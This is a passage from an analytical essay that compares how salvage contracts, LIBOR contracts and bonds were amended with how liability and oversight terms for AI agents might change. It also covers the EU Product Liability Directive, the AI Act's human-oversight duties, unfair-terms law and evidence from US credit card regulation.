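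The tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off Brittany in 1978. In 1979, major spills released about 483,000 tons of oil. Lloyd's approved a new edition of its standard salvage contract in 1980. For the first time, the contract required salvors of laden oil tankers to use their best endeavours to stop oil escaping, and it guaranteed them some payment even if they saved no property. If the ordinary reward was too small, the shipowner had to top it up to as much as 115% of the salvor's reasonable expenses.

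A 1989 treaty extended the idea to other ships that threatened the environment. A salvor could recover its expenses, including a "fair rate" for its equipment and staff, and could receive up to double that amount if it prevented or reduced the damage. The treaty came into force only in 1996, but parties could adopt its key provisions by contract from 1990, when Lloyd's included them in that year's edition of the form.

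### A court ruling and the clause that followed

Nobody had settled whether a "fair rate" included profit. After the rescue of the *Nagasaki Spirit*, an arbitrator allowed $16,000 a day for one tug that cost $1,990 a day on average to run and would have earned about $7,000 on an ordinary commercial tow. On the arbitrator's figures, the salvor was due about S$3.1 million (Singapore dollars) on top of its ordinary reward. An appeal arbitrator raised the ordinary reward and cut the tug's rate by more than half, which left nothing extra to pay.

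The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Semco Salvage v. Lancer Navigation Co* (1997) that the rate covered expenses but not profit. The salvor argued that companies would not keep tugs ready for emergencies if they could only break even when a rescue failed. The court replied that guaranteed expenses were already a large improvement on "no cure, no pay", and that salvors could profit from the increase for preventing damage.

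The shipowners' liability insurers, known as P&I clubs, had won on this point but were also unhappy with the rules. UK P&I Club's *Amendment to Lloyd's Open Form Special Compensation P&I Clause (SCOPIC)* (1999) cites long, expensive arbitrations and salvors with a reason to extend the work. Salvors and clubs negotiated a replacement, with the insurers of ships and cargo joining later. The clubs recommended the new clause, SCOPIC, for every Lloyd's contract signed from 1 August 1999, for an initial two-year trial.

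SCOPIC lets a salvor switch to a fixed price list plus 25% without proving any threat to the environment. In exchange, salvors gave up the chance of a larger increase, and shipowners gained the right to put an observer on board and to end the arrangement on five days' notice. The clause also discourages salvors from using it unnecessarily. If the ordinary reward is $5 million and the SCOPIC figure is $3 million, the salvor loses a quarter of the difference, or $500,000.

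The table compares these rules using invented figures. A salvor does work costing $2 million on a laden tanker and saves property worth $500,000. Its reward is the full $500,000. The example assumes that every payment method values the work at $2 million.

| Rule | Total the salvor receives |
|---|---|
| "No cure, no pay" | $500,000 |
| 1980 form | Up to $2.3 million |
| 1989 treaty, no damage prevented | $2 million |
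| 1989 treaty, damage prevented or reduced | Up to $4 million |
| SCOPIC, used from the start | $2.5 million |

It is unclear how much pollution these changes prevented, but they gave salvors a reason to attempt rescues that would previously have lost money. In practice, P&I clubs pay the extra compensation. They insure shipowners against pollution claims, so they save money when a salvor prevents a spill. Coastal residents were not parties to the contract, but their potential claims gave the clubs a reason to support safer terms.

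An agent provider's insurer would have a similar reason to pay for precautions if outsiders could win large claims for harm that agents cause. It could do so without signing the customer's contract. P&I clubs do not usually sign salvage contracts, so they and the salvors agreed on a separate, non-binding code of practice. Turner knew of only two attempts to shift the cost of SCOPIC onto property insurers, which suggests that an informal agreement can work in a small industry.

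Existing contracts caused little difficulty because each covered a single rescue, but old editions could remain in use. According to West P&I's *Revisions to the LOF contract and the SCOPIC clause*, a later version of SCOPIC was compatible with the 1990, 1995 and 2000 editions. Lloyd's also could not make anyone choose its form. Turner warned that property insurers might prefer contracts paid at a daily rate. In September 2024, the International Chamber of Shipping's *New Lloyd's Open Form Default Clause introduced today* described a new insurance clause intended to help keep the form in use.

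### Replacing the LIBOR interest rate

LIBOR was a set of benchmark interest rates meant to reflect what large banks paid to borrow from one another. A business might borrow at LIBOR plus two percentage points, so its payments rose and fell with the benchmark. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators found attempts to manipulate LIBOR. The figures that the banks submitted were also based on few actual loans.

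American regulators warned in 2013 that banks might stop contributing to LIBOR. The Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) in 2014 to find a replacement. According to ARRC (2023), most firms did not take the warnings seriously until July 2017, when the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that the banks had agreed to contribute only until the end of 2021. The deadline for the main dollar rates was later extended to 30 June 2023.

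Many contracts had a fallback, a term for what to do if LIBOR was unavailable. Some fallbacks required the parties to ask banks for quotes, which was unlikely to work if banks no longer wanted to provide them. Others used the last published rate, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. Whether the borrower or the lender gained would have depended on that last rate.

Most of the money was in derivatives, here meaning contracts whose payments depend on an interest rate. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) publishes standard definitions for them. The first official request for better fallbacks came in July 2016, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* (2021). ISDA's new definitions took effect on 25 January 2021. New contracts that used them included the improved fallback unless the parties excluded it.

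For existing contracts, ISDA wrote a protocol, an amendment that a firm could sign once. It changed the firm's contracts with every other firm that had also signed. A bank with 500 trading partners could therefore avoid 500 separate negotiations. ISDA (2020) reported 257 signatories at the launch in October 2020, which made 32,896 possible pairs:

257 × 256 ÷ 2 = 32,896

More than 12,000 entities had signed by the time the protocol took effect three months later, according to ISDA's *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives* (2021). There were about 72 million possible pairs of signatories, although most pairs had no contract between them.

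The protocol changed a contract only if both parties had signed it, so a protocol with few signatories achieves little. If firms in a market trade with one another at random, a quarter of the contracts change when half the firms sign, and 81% change when 90% sign. Each new signature makes the protocol more useful to everyone else, and this network benefit favours the new term over the old one.

### Contracts that nobody could amend

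Bonds and loans had no such protocol. ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) estimates that about $5 trillion of them would still be outstanding after June 2023. Bonds under American law were the hardest to amend because they typically required the consent of every holder. English and European bonds generally did not require this, and far more of them had already been amended.

An issuer could offer to swap its old bonds for new ones. The Federal Farm Credit Banks Funding Corporation did this in 2020 and replaced $1.6 billion, or 83% of the amount covered by its offer, leaving the other 17% unchanged.

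Congress dealt with the rest in March 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *LIBOR contracts* provision, a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve replaced LIBOR in any contract that named neither another rate nor a person to choose one. The law cancelled fallbacks that depended on polling banks and protected people who used the new rate from lawsuits. Parties could opt out in writing. In July 2023, ARRC (2023) reported that the replacements under the law had taken effect "without issue".

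The transition away from LIBOR still took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work, even though two features that agent contracts lack made it easier. Everyone knew that LIBOR would end, so keeping the old term was not a realistic choice. The replacement rates also included an adjustment for the historical gap between them and LIBOR, which was meant to limit how much either side gained or lost. By contrast, raising a provider's liability cap from one year's fees to five would deliberately move losses from the customer to the provider, so the provider would have much more reason to refuse.

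### Who had the power to amend

| Contracts | Who could change an existing contract | What happened to existing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Salvage on Lloyd's Open Form | The salvor and the shipowner | Each ended with its rescue |
| LIBOR derivatives held through a clearing house | The clearing house, under its rulebook | Two large clearing houses proposed converting theirs before the deadline |
| Other LIBOR derivatives | The two parties | Changed if both signed the protocol or agreed separately |
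| Older government bonds in New York | Every holder, for payment terms | Kept the old rule until repayment or exchange |
| LIBOR bonds under American law | Usually every holder | Congress supplied a rate if the contract had no workable one |

The power to amend mattered most for existing contracts. It did not reliably predict when the wording of new ones would change. Lloyd's controlled its own form but added the exception for tankers only 13 years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. The New York bond market adopted a new norm within a year after Mexico changed its wording, even though nobody controlled the wording across the market.

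In all three cases, something outside the contract made the old wording harder to keep. Bond issuers feared the IMF's plan, P&I clubs faced pollution claims, and the banks' withdrawal was about to end LIBOR. A custodian or a coordinating group could then make the change easier and faster. Revising the terms for AI agents may therefore require outside pressure on the provider as well as a better clause.

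### Agent contracts on the same scale

A provider with click-through terms has more control than Lloyd's or ISDA had. It writes the form, is a party to every contract that uses it, and can often change existing contracts by posting a new version. OpenAI changed its wording for agents in this way in September 2026. A clearing house has a similar power over the contracts it holds, but it stands between two traders and does not normally gain when one of them loses. A provider, however, saves money at its customers' expense when it lowers its own liability.

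This makes click-through terms easy to change, but only if the provider wants to change them. Posting a higher cap would cost almost nothing, but in the earlier example of 100 customers, the expected claims would cost the provider between $24,000 and $1.2 million a year.

Suppose the provider's agents have deleted several customers' databases. The provider could use the same power over its terms to promise that it will keep a separate backup and pay for the recovery if the backup fails, or to make customers responsible for every deletion. Either change could reach all its customers within days, and the second is cheaper for the provider unless customers leave, insurers object or a regulator steps in.

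This power has limits. A signed order form may take priority over the posted terms, as Cognition's does, and some contracts can be changed only with notice or both parties' consent. A customer could also dispute whether a new disclaimer applies to harm that happened before the provider posted it. But many small customers will not read the notice or will find it too costly to object.

Templates such as Common Paper's are closer to Lloyd's Open Form, because the publisher can revise the wording but cannot make companies adopt the new edition. Old editions will probably stay in use longer than they do in salvage, because a subscription that renews automatically can last longer than a salvage operation. A template could speed up adoption by requiring the parties to consider the latest edition at each renewal.

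Each negotiated contract is between two companies, as most derivatives outside clearing houses were. An industry group could write a protocol that changes the existing contracts between any provider and customer that both sign it. For example, suppose that 20 providers have negotiated contracts with 5,000 customers, and each customer has three. Changing the 15,000 contracts separately would take 15,000 negotiations, while a protocol would need at most 5,020 signatures. If every provider and 60% of customers signed, 9,000 contracts would change.

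The number of providers matters more than the number of customers, because each provider is a party to hundreds of contracts. If only half the providers signed and their customers were typical, the total would fall to 4,500. Providers might agree to a common format for logs or a customer's right to stop an agent immediately, since these cost relatively little and could help both sides after an accident. They would be much less likely to sign a protocol that raised their liability caps. A trial period, like the one for SCOPIC, might persuade some to accept a moderate increase.

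Terms that are hard to change can also protect customers. The unanimity rule made American bonds difficult to amend when LIBOR ended, but it also prevented a majority of holders from reducing what the others were owed. A bank that negotiates the right to stop an AI agent would similarly want to prevent the provider from changing that right on its own. The right would be safer in a signed contract that neither party can amend alone than in a policy on the provider's website.

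## What law can override in agent contracts

One party can't remove a term from a signed contract alone, but both parties can agree to drop it. Protections required by legislation are stronger because they apply regardless of the contract's terms. Most of these mandatory rules protect individuals. They usually let one business shift a financial loss to another, which is what most agent contracts do.

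### Injuries under the EU's new product liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

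Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A cap of twelve months' fees would have no effect on that person's claim. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm from a defective agent | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient receives the wrong dose and falls ill | Yes |
| A heating system overheats and burns down a home | Yes |
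| An assistant deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | No |
| A support agent issues $900,000 in wrongful refunds | No |
| A screening agent wrongly rejects a job applicant | No, unless it causes a medically recognised injury |

Damaged property is excluded only if its owner used it exclusively for work, so a laptop used both at home and at work is covered. The wording on data is narrower and covers only data "not used for professional purposes", which may exclude a file that the owner used for both work and personal purposes.

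ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the gap with the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive will not change that, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It does cover financial losses that result from an injury, such as the lost wages of someone who can no longer work.

### What happens to a review duty

Suppose a clinic's contract requires its staff to check every dose an agent proposes. A nurse approves a wrong dose without looking, and the patient suffers €500,000 of harm. If the agent was defective, its provider owes the patient the full amount despite the clinic's failure to check, because Article 13 does not let a manufacturer pay less when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm.

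The contract can still decide who ultimately pays. If the clinic promised to indemnify the provider for poor oversight, the provider can try to recover the €500,000 from the clinic, subject to national law. The Directive then protects the patient but gives the provider little extra reason to improve the agent, because the provider bears the loss only if the indemnity fails or the clinic cannot pay.

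The developer of the underlying model may also be liable to the patient, as the maker of a defective component. The patient could sue either company for the whole amount. If the patient chose the agent company, and its contract with the developer capped the developer's liability at €50,000, the agent company might have to bear the other €450,000. If the patient chose the developer, the developer would pay first and then seek a contribution from the agent company. The Directive leaves such claims between businesses to national law, except that it lets a company that uses a small supplier's software component waive its right to recover from that supplier.

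A review duty might matter more when the injured person accepted it. The Directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a provider could argue that this applies to a consumer who ignored an instruction to check the agent's work. Courts will have to decide how far that argument can go before it becomes a contractual limit on liability, which Article 15 forbids.

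The law also makes it easier for the injured person to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant material, and if the provider doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The provider can rebut these presumptions, but it would need good records of what the agent did. Faults introduced by updates also count if the provider controls the updates, even if the original agent was safe.

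### Which countries are ready

A directive works mainly through national legislation, and much of that legislation was late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

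The German Bundestag has since passed its new product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) listed the vote for 8 October, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the law passed that week. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes.

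The delay matters because, under general EU law, an individual usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured by an agent in a country without the new law may have to rely on the old rules, though courts there must interpret them in line with the Directive as far as possible.

National rules will still differ in some respects after every country has implemented the Directive. It lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help providers whose agents fail in unexpected ways. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

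Agents already on the market stay under the old rules at first. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an existing product under the new rules. Providers replace their models often, so many older agents may soon be covered too.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with other kinds of claim, but it was withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

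### Human oversight under the AI Act

Public authorities enforce the duties in the EU's AI Act regardless of who has agreed to pay for a loss. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider must design such a system so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. The deployer, the business that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

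A contract can settle who pays for this work, but it cannot transfer the provider's design duty to the customer. If a lender's agent has no working stop function, the provider is still out of compliance, even if the contract makes the lender responsible for review.

Under an amendment that the Council approved in June 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. They would probably never apply to the refund agent, because issuing refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

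*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's roles fit agents poorly. The Act assumes that a system has a fairly stable purpose when it reaches the market, and that the provider can be distinguished from the deployer. A general-purpose agent may answer emails one day and rank job applicants the next. The Act's accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to tasks with no single correct answer, such as dividing a limited housing budget between applicants.

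Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. Disclaiming a high-risk use in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that the use was feasible and foreseeable.

Suppose a retailer buys a general office agent and uses it to reject job applicants. If the provider's website advertises hiring as a use, a contract clause forbidding that use will probably not protect the provider. If all the provider's materials exclude hiring, the retailer may become the legal provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose. The original provider would normally have to give the retailer documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But the amended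 Act removes that duty if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

The amendment therefore gives providers a reason to add a standard list of forbidden uses. A customer that ignored the list would take on the provider's legal duties while losing its right to the information needed to perform them. A mandatory rule can thus lead providers to add new boilerplate, which may leave oversight with the company that knows less about the model.

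Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Like private templates, such terms could reduce drafting costs and give companies a common starting point, but a supplier could refuse them and offer its own.

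Other companies may first encounter the Act through a customer's contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European businesses pass the Act's requirements to foreign suppliers through audit rights, warranties and indemnities. A company in Lagos that supplies credit scores to a European bank might have to show how it tests its model and how people oversee it. Agreeing to this would not make the company subject to every duty in the Act, but the company could lose the contract if it refused.

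### Unfair terms between businesses

Ordinary contract law governs most financial losses between businesses, and which terms it can override depends heavily on the country. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's written standard terms. The court considers factors including the parties' bargaining power, the supplier's resources and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss.

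Courts applying this test reached opposite results in two software cases. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, faulty software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the courts refused to enforce the cap. The supplier had insurance of £50 million. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a customer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap roughly equal to the system's £105,000 price, reasoning that two experienced businesses of similar bargaining strength had negotiated the deal.

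The rejected cap would have covered about 8% of the loss and the accepted one about 2%, so the size of the shortfall did not decide the cases. The refund agent's cap covers just under 7%. A small British retailer that accepted that cap without negotiating would have a fair argument that it was unreasonable, but a bank that had bargained over the clause would have a weaker one, even if it failed to change the figure.

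A provider can often avoid the test through its choice of law. The main controls do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. A provider that chooses Californian law will usually avoid them too, unless it chose that law mainly to evade the Act.

The EU has no general law on unfair terms between businesses, because its main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. Some member states go further. German courts, for example, review standard terms between businesses and often refuse to let a supplier limit its liability for breaching an essential duty to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. Under that approach, a court could well refuse to enforce a cap of twelve months' fees in an agent provider's standard terms.

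The EU's Data Act adds a narrower control, which has applied since September 2025. An unfair term about access to data, or about liability for breaching data duties, does not bind a business if another business imposed it. Such a term is always unfair if it excludes liability for gross negligence. The rule could help a customer whose provider refused to hand over data, but it would not affect a cap on losses from wrongful payments.

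American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, lets a seller exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts presume an exclusion is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial. Software subscriptions may fall outside the Code, though courts tend to apply similar principles to them.

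The law restricts how far a contract can limit liability for extreme conduct. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), New York's highest court held that an alarm company could not use its contract to escape liability for gross negligence after a dispatcher failed to report a fire. Cognition's agreement already removes its limits for gross negligence, so this rule would give its customers little extra protection. Most American courts would still apply the cap to the ordinary fault in the refund example.

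### Governments as buyers

Governments can also change agent contracts by writing terms for their own purchases. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for AI in 2023 and revised them in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, provide documentation and build in human oversight. A city that used it to buy an agent for housing applications would have a contractual right to these measures before the AI Act's duties begin. But the clauses leave liability to the main contract, so the supplier's usual cap on liability could remain. They also have little effect on a provider's power to restrict use, because they are based on a purpose that the buyer and supplier agree on.

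In March 2026, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, proposed a clause that would weaken that power considerably. The clause would let the government use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose, and would stop the AI from refusing work because of the contractor's own discretionary policies.

The draft would conflict with the way model developers pass their rules through agent companies to customers. An agent company might have promised a developer that its customers would follow the developer's usage policy, then have to promise the government that the policy would not restrict lawful use. It could keep both promises only if the developer agreed to an exception. A large buyer can therefore add safeguards but also remove restrictions on use, including those a developer adopted for safety. The draft would bind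 a contractor only if the agency put it into a contract.

### When a new law reopens the contract

Mandatory law overrides any contract term that conflicts with it, whether or not the contract anticipates the conflict. A change-of-law clause settles the consequences, such as who pays for compliance. It usually defines which changes count, requires one party to notify the other, and gives both parties a period to renegotiate. A stronger clause also provides for a price adjustment or a right to leave the contract if they fail to agree.

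GitLaw's template lets either side ask to renegotiate if a new law raises its costs or liability. Suppose a rule adds $6,000 a year to the cost of the $60,000 refund agent. The provider could ask for a 10% price increase, but the retailer might offer to accept fewer features instead. If the contract requires only negotiation, the provider may have to bear the extra cost until the contract ends. The LIBOR statute, by contrast, put a replacement rate directly into contracts that had no workable one.

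The definition of a change needs care. The Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, so a customer who signed in 2026 could argue that the provider had already allowed for it. But a national law implementing it in 2027 might count as a change. The AI Act's delay could also count, in the customer's favour. A lender that agreed to pay extra for compliance by August 2026 might ask for some of that money back.

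These clauses can extend the effect of a narrow rule to other contract terms. A provider facing new liability for injuries might use the renegotiation to ask for a lower cap on its liability for financial losses or a wider indemnity. A customer could limit this by allowing renegotiation only of terms that the new law directly affects.

### Evidence from credit cards

The American credit card market offers useful evidence on whether companies respond this way. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 restricted late fees and some interest rate increases. It also banned fees for exceeding a credit limit unless the customer had agreed to them in advance. Card companies could still raise many other charges.

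In *Credit Card Pricing*, Bar-Gill and Bubb (2012) explain why the outcome was uncertain. If competition had already pushed profits close to zero, companies would have to recover the lost fees elsewhere. A company with more market power could absorb some of the loss, because raising a visible price might drive customers away. Companies might also raise charges that customers rarely notice.

They compared contracts from 49 card issuers before and after most of the rules took effect:

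| Term | Before | After | Directly regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $16.72 | $5.98 | Yes |
| Maximum fee for a first late payment | $30.54 | $25.57 | Yes |
| Annual fee | $17.63 | $13.01 | No |
| Interest rate on purchases | 14.30% | 14.75% | No |
| Interest rate on cash advances | 17.08% | 18.11% | No |

Of the twelve unregulated terms they measured, only the rate on cash advances changed by a statistically significant amount. This is weak support for the idea that companies raise charges customers overlook. If the twelve tests were independent and no term had really changed, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong. The financial crisis was also affecting credit at the time. The data show which contracts companies offered, but not how many customers had each one.

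*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, makes a better comparison, between consumer cards and small business cards, which the law did not cover. Using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks, it estimates that the limits on fees saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. Its best estimate is that higher interest charges offset about none of these savings, though it could rule out only an offset of more than 61% of them. It also cites a study of a different law, a cap on debit card fees, which found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue.

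The comparison also suggests that protection did not fully spread to businesses. If banks had cut fees equally on both kinds of card, Agarwal and colleagues would have found no difference between them. The legal boundary mattered even though the same banks sold both kinds, often through the same business units.

Some changes did go beyond the regulated fees. CFPB (2013), a review by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that many card agreements had become shorter and easier to understand, although the law did not require this. The bureau could not tell how much of this the law had caused. It was more confident about the effect of the rules on interest rates. Companies raised the rate on about 15% of accounts each year before the law and about 2% afterwards, according to CFPB's *The Credit CARD Act turns one*.

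On this evidence, a mandatory rule mainly changes the term it names. A ban on excluding liability for injuries would probably leave the one-year cap on business losses unchanged. But most of the credit card evidence concerns prices, and an agent provider could also respond by changing other terms. Suppose the Directive costs a provider $1.2 million a year across 1,000 customers, each paying $60,000. The provider could raise its price by 2%, which customers would notice, or ask them for a wider indemnity, which few could put a price on. The indemnity seems more tempting, particularly in contracts that customers do not negotiate.

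Researchers could use the Directive to test whether providers pass new liability on to their customers. They could save providers' European and American terms from before 9 December 2026 and compare them with those in force two years later. If customers' indemnities for injuries widened in Europe but not in the United States, providers were probably passing the new liability on. Researchers should also compare the caps on financial losses, to see whether providers changed terms that the Directive does not affect.
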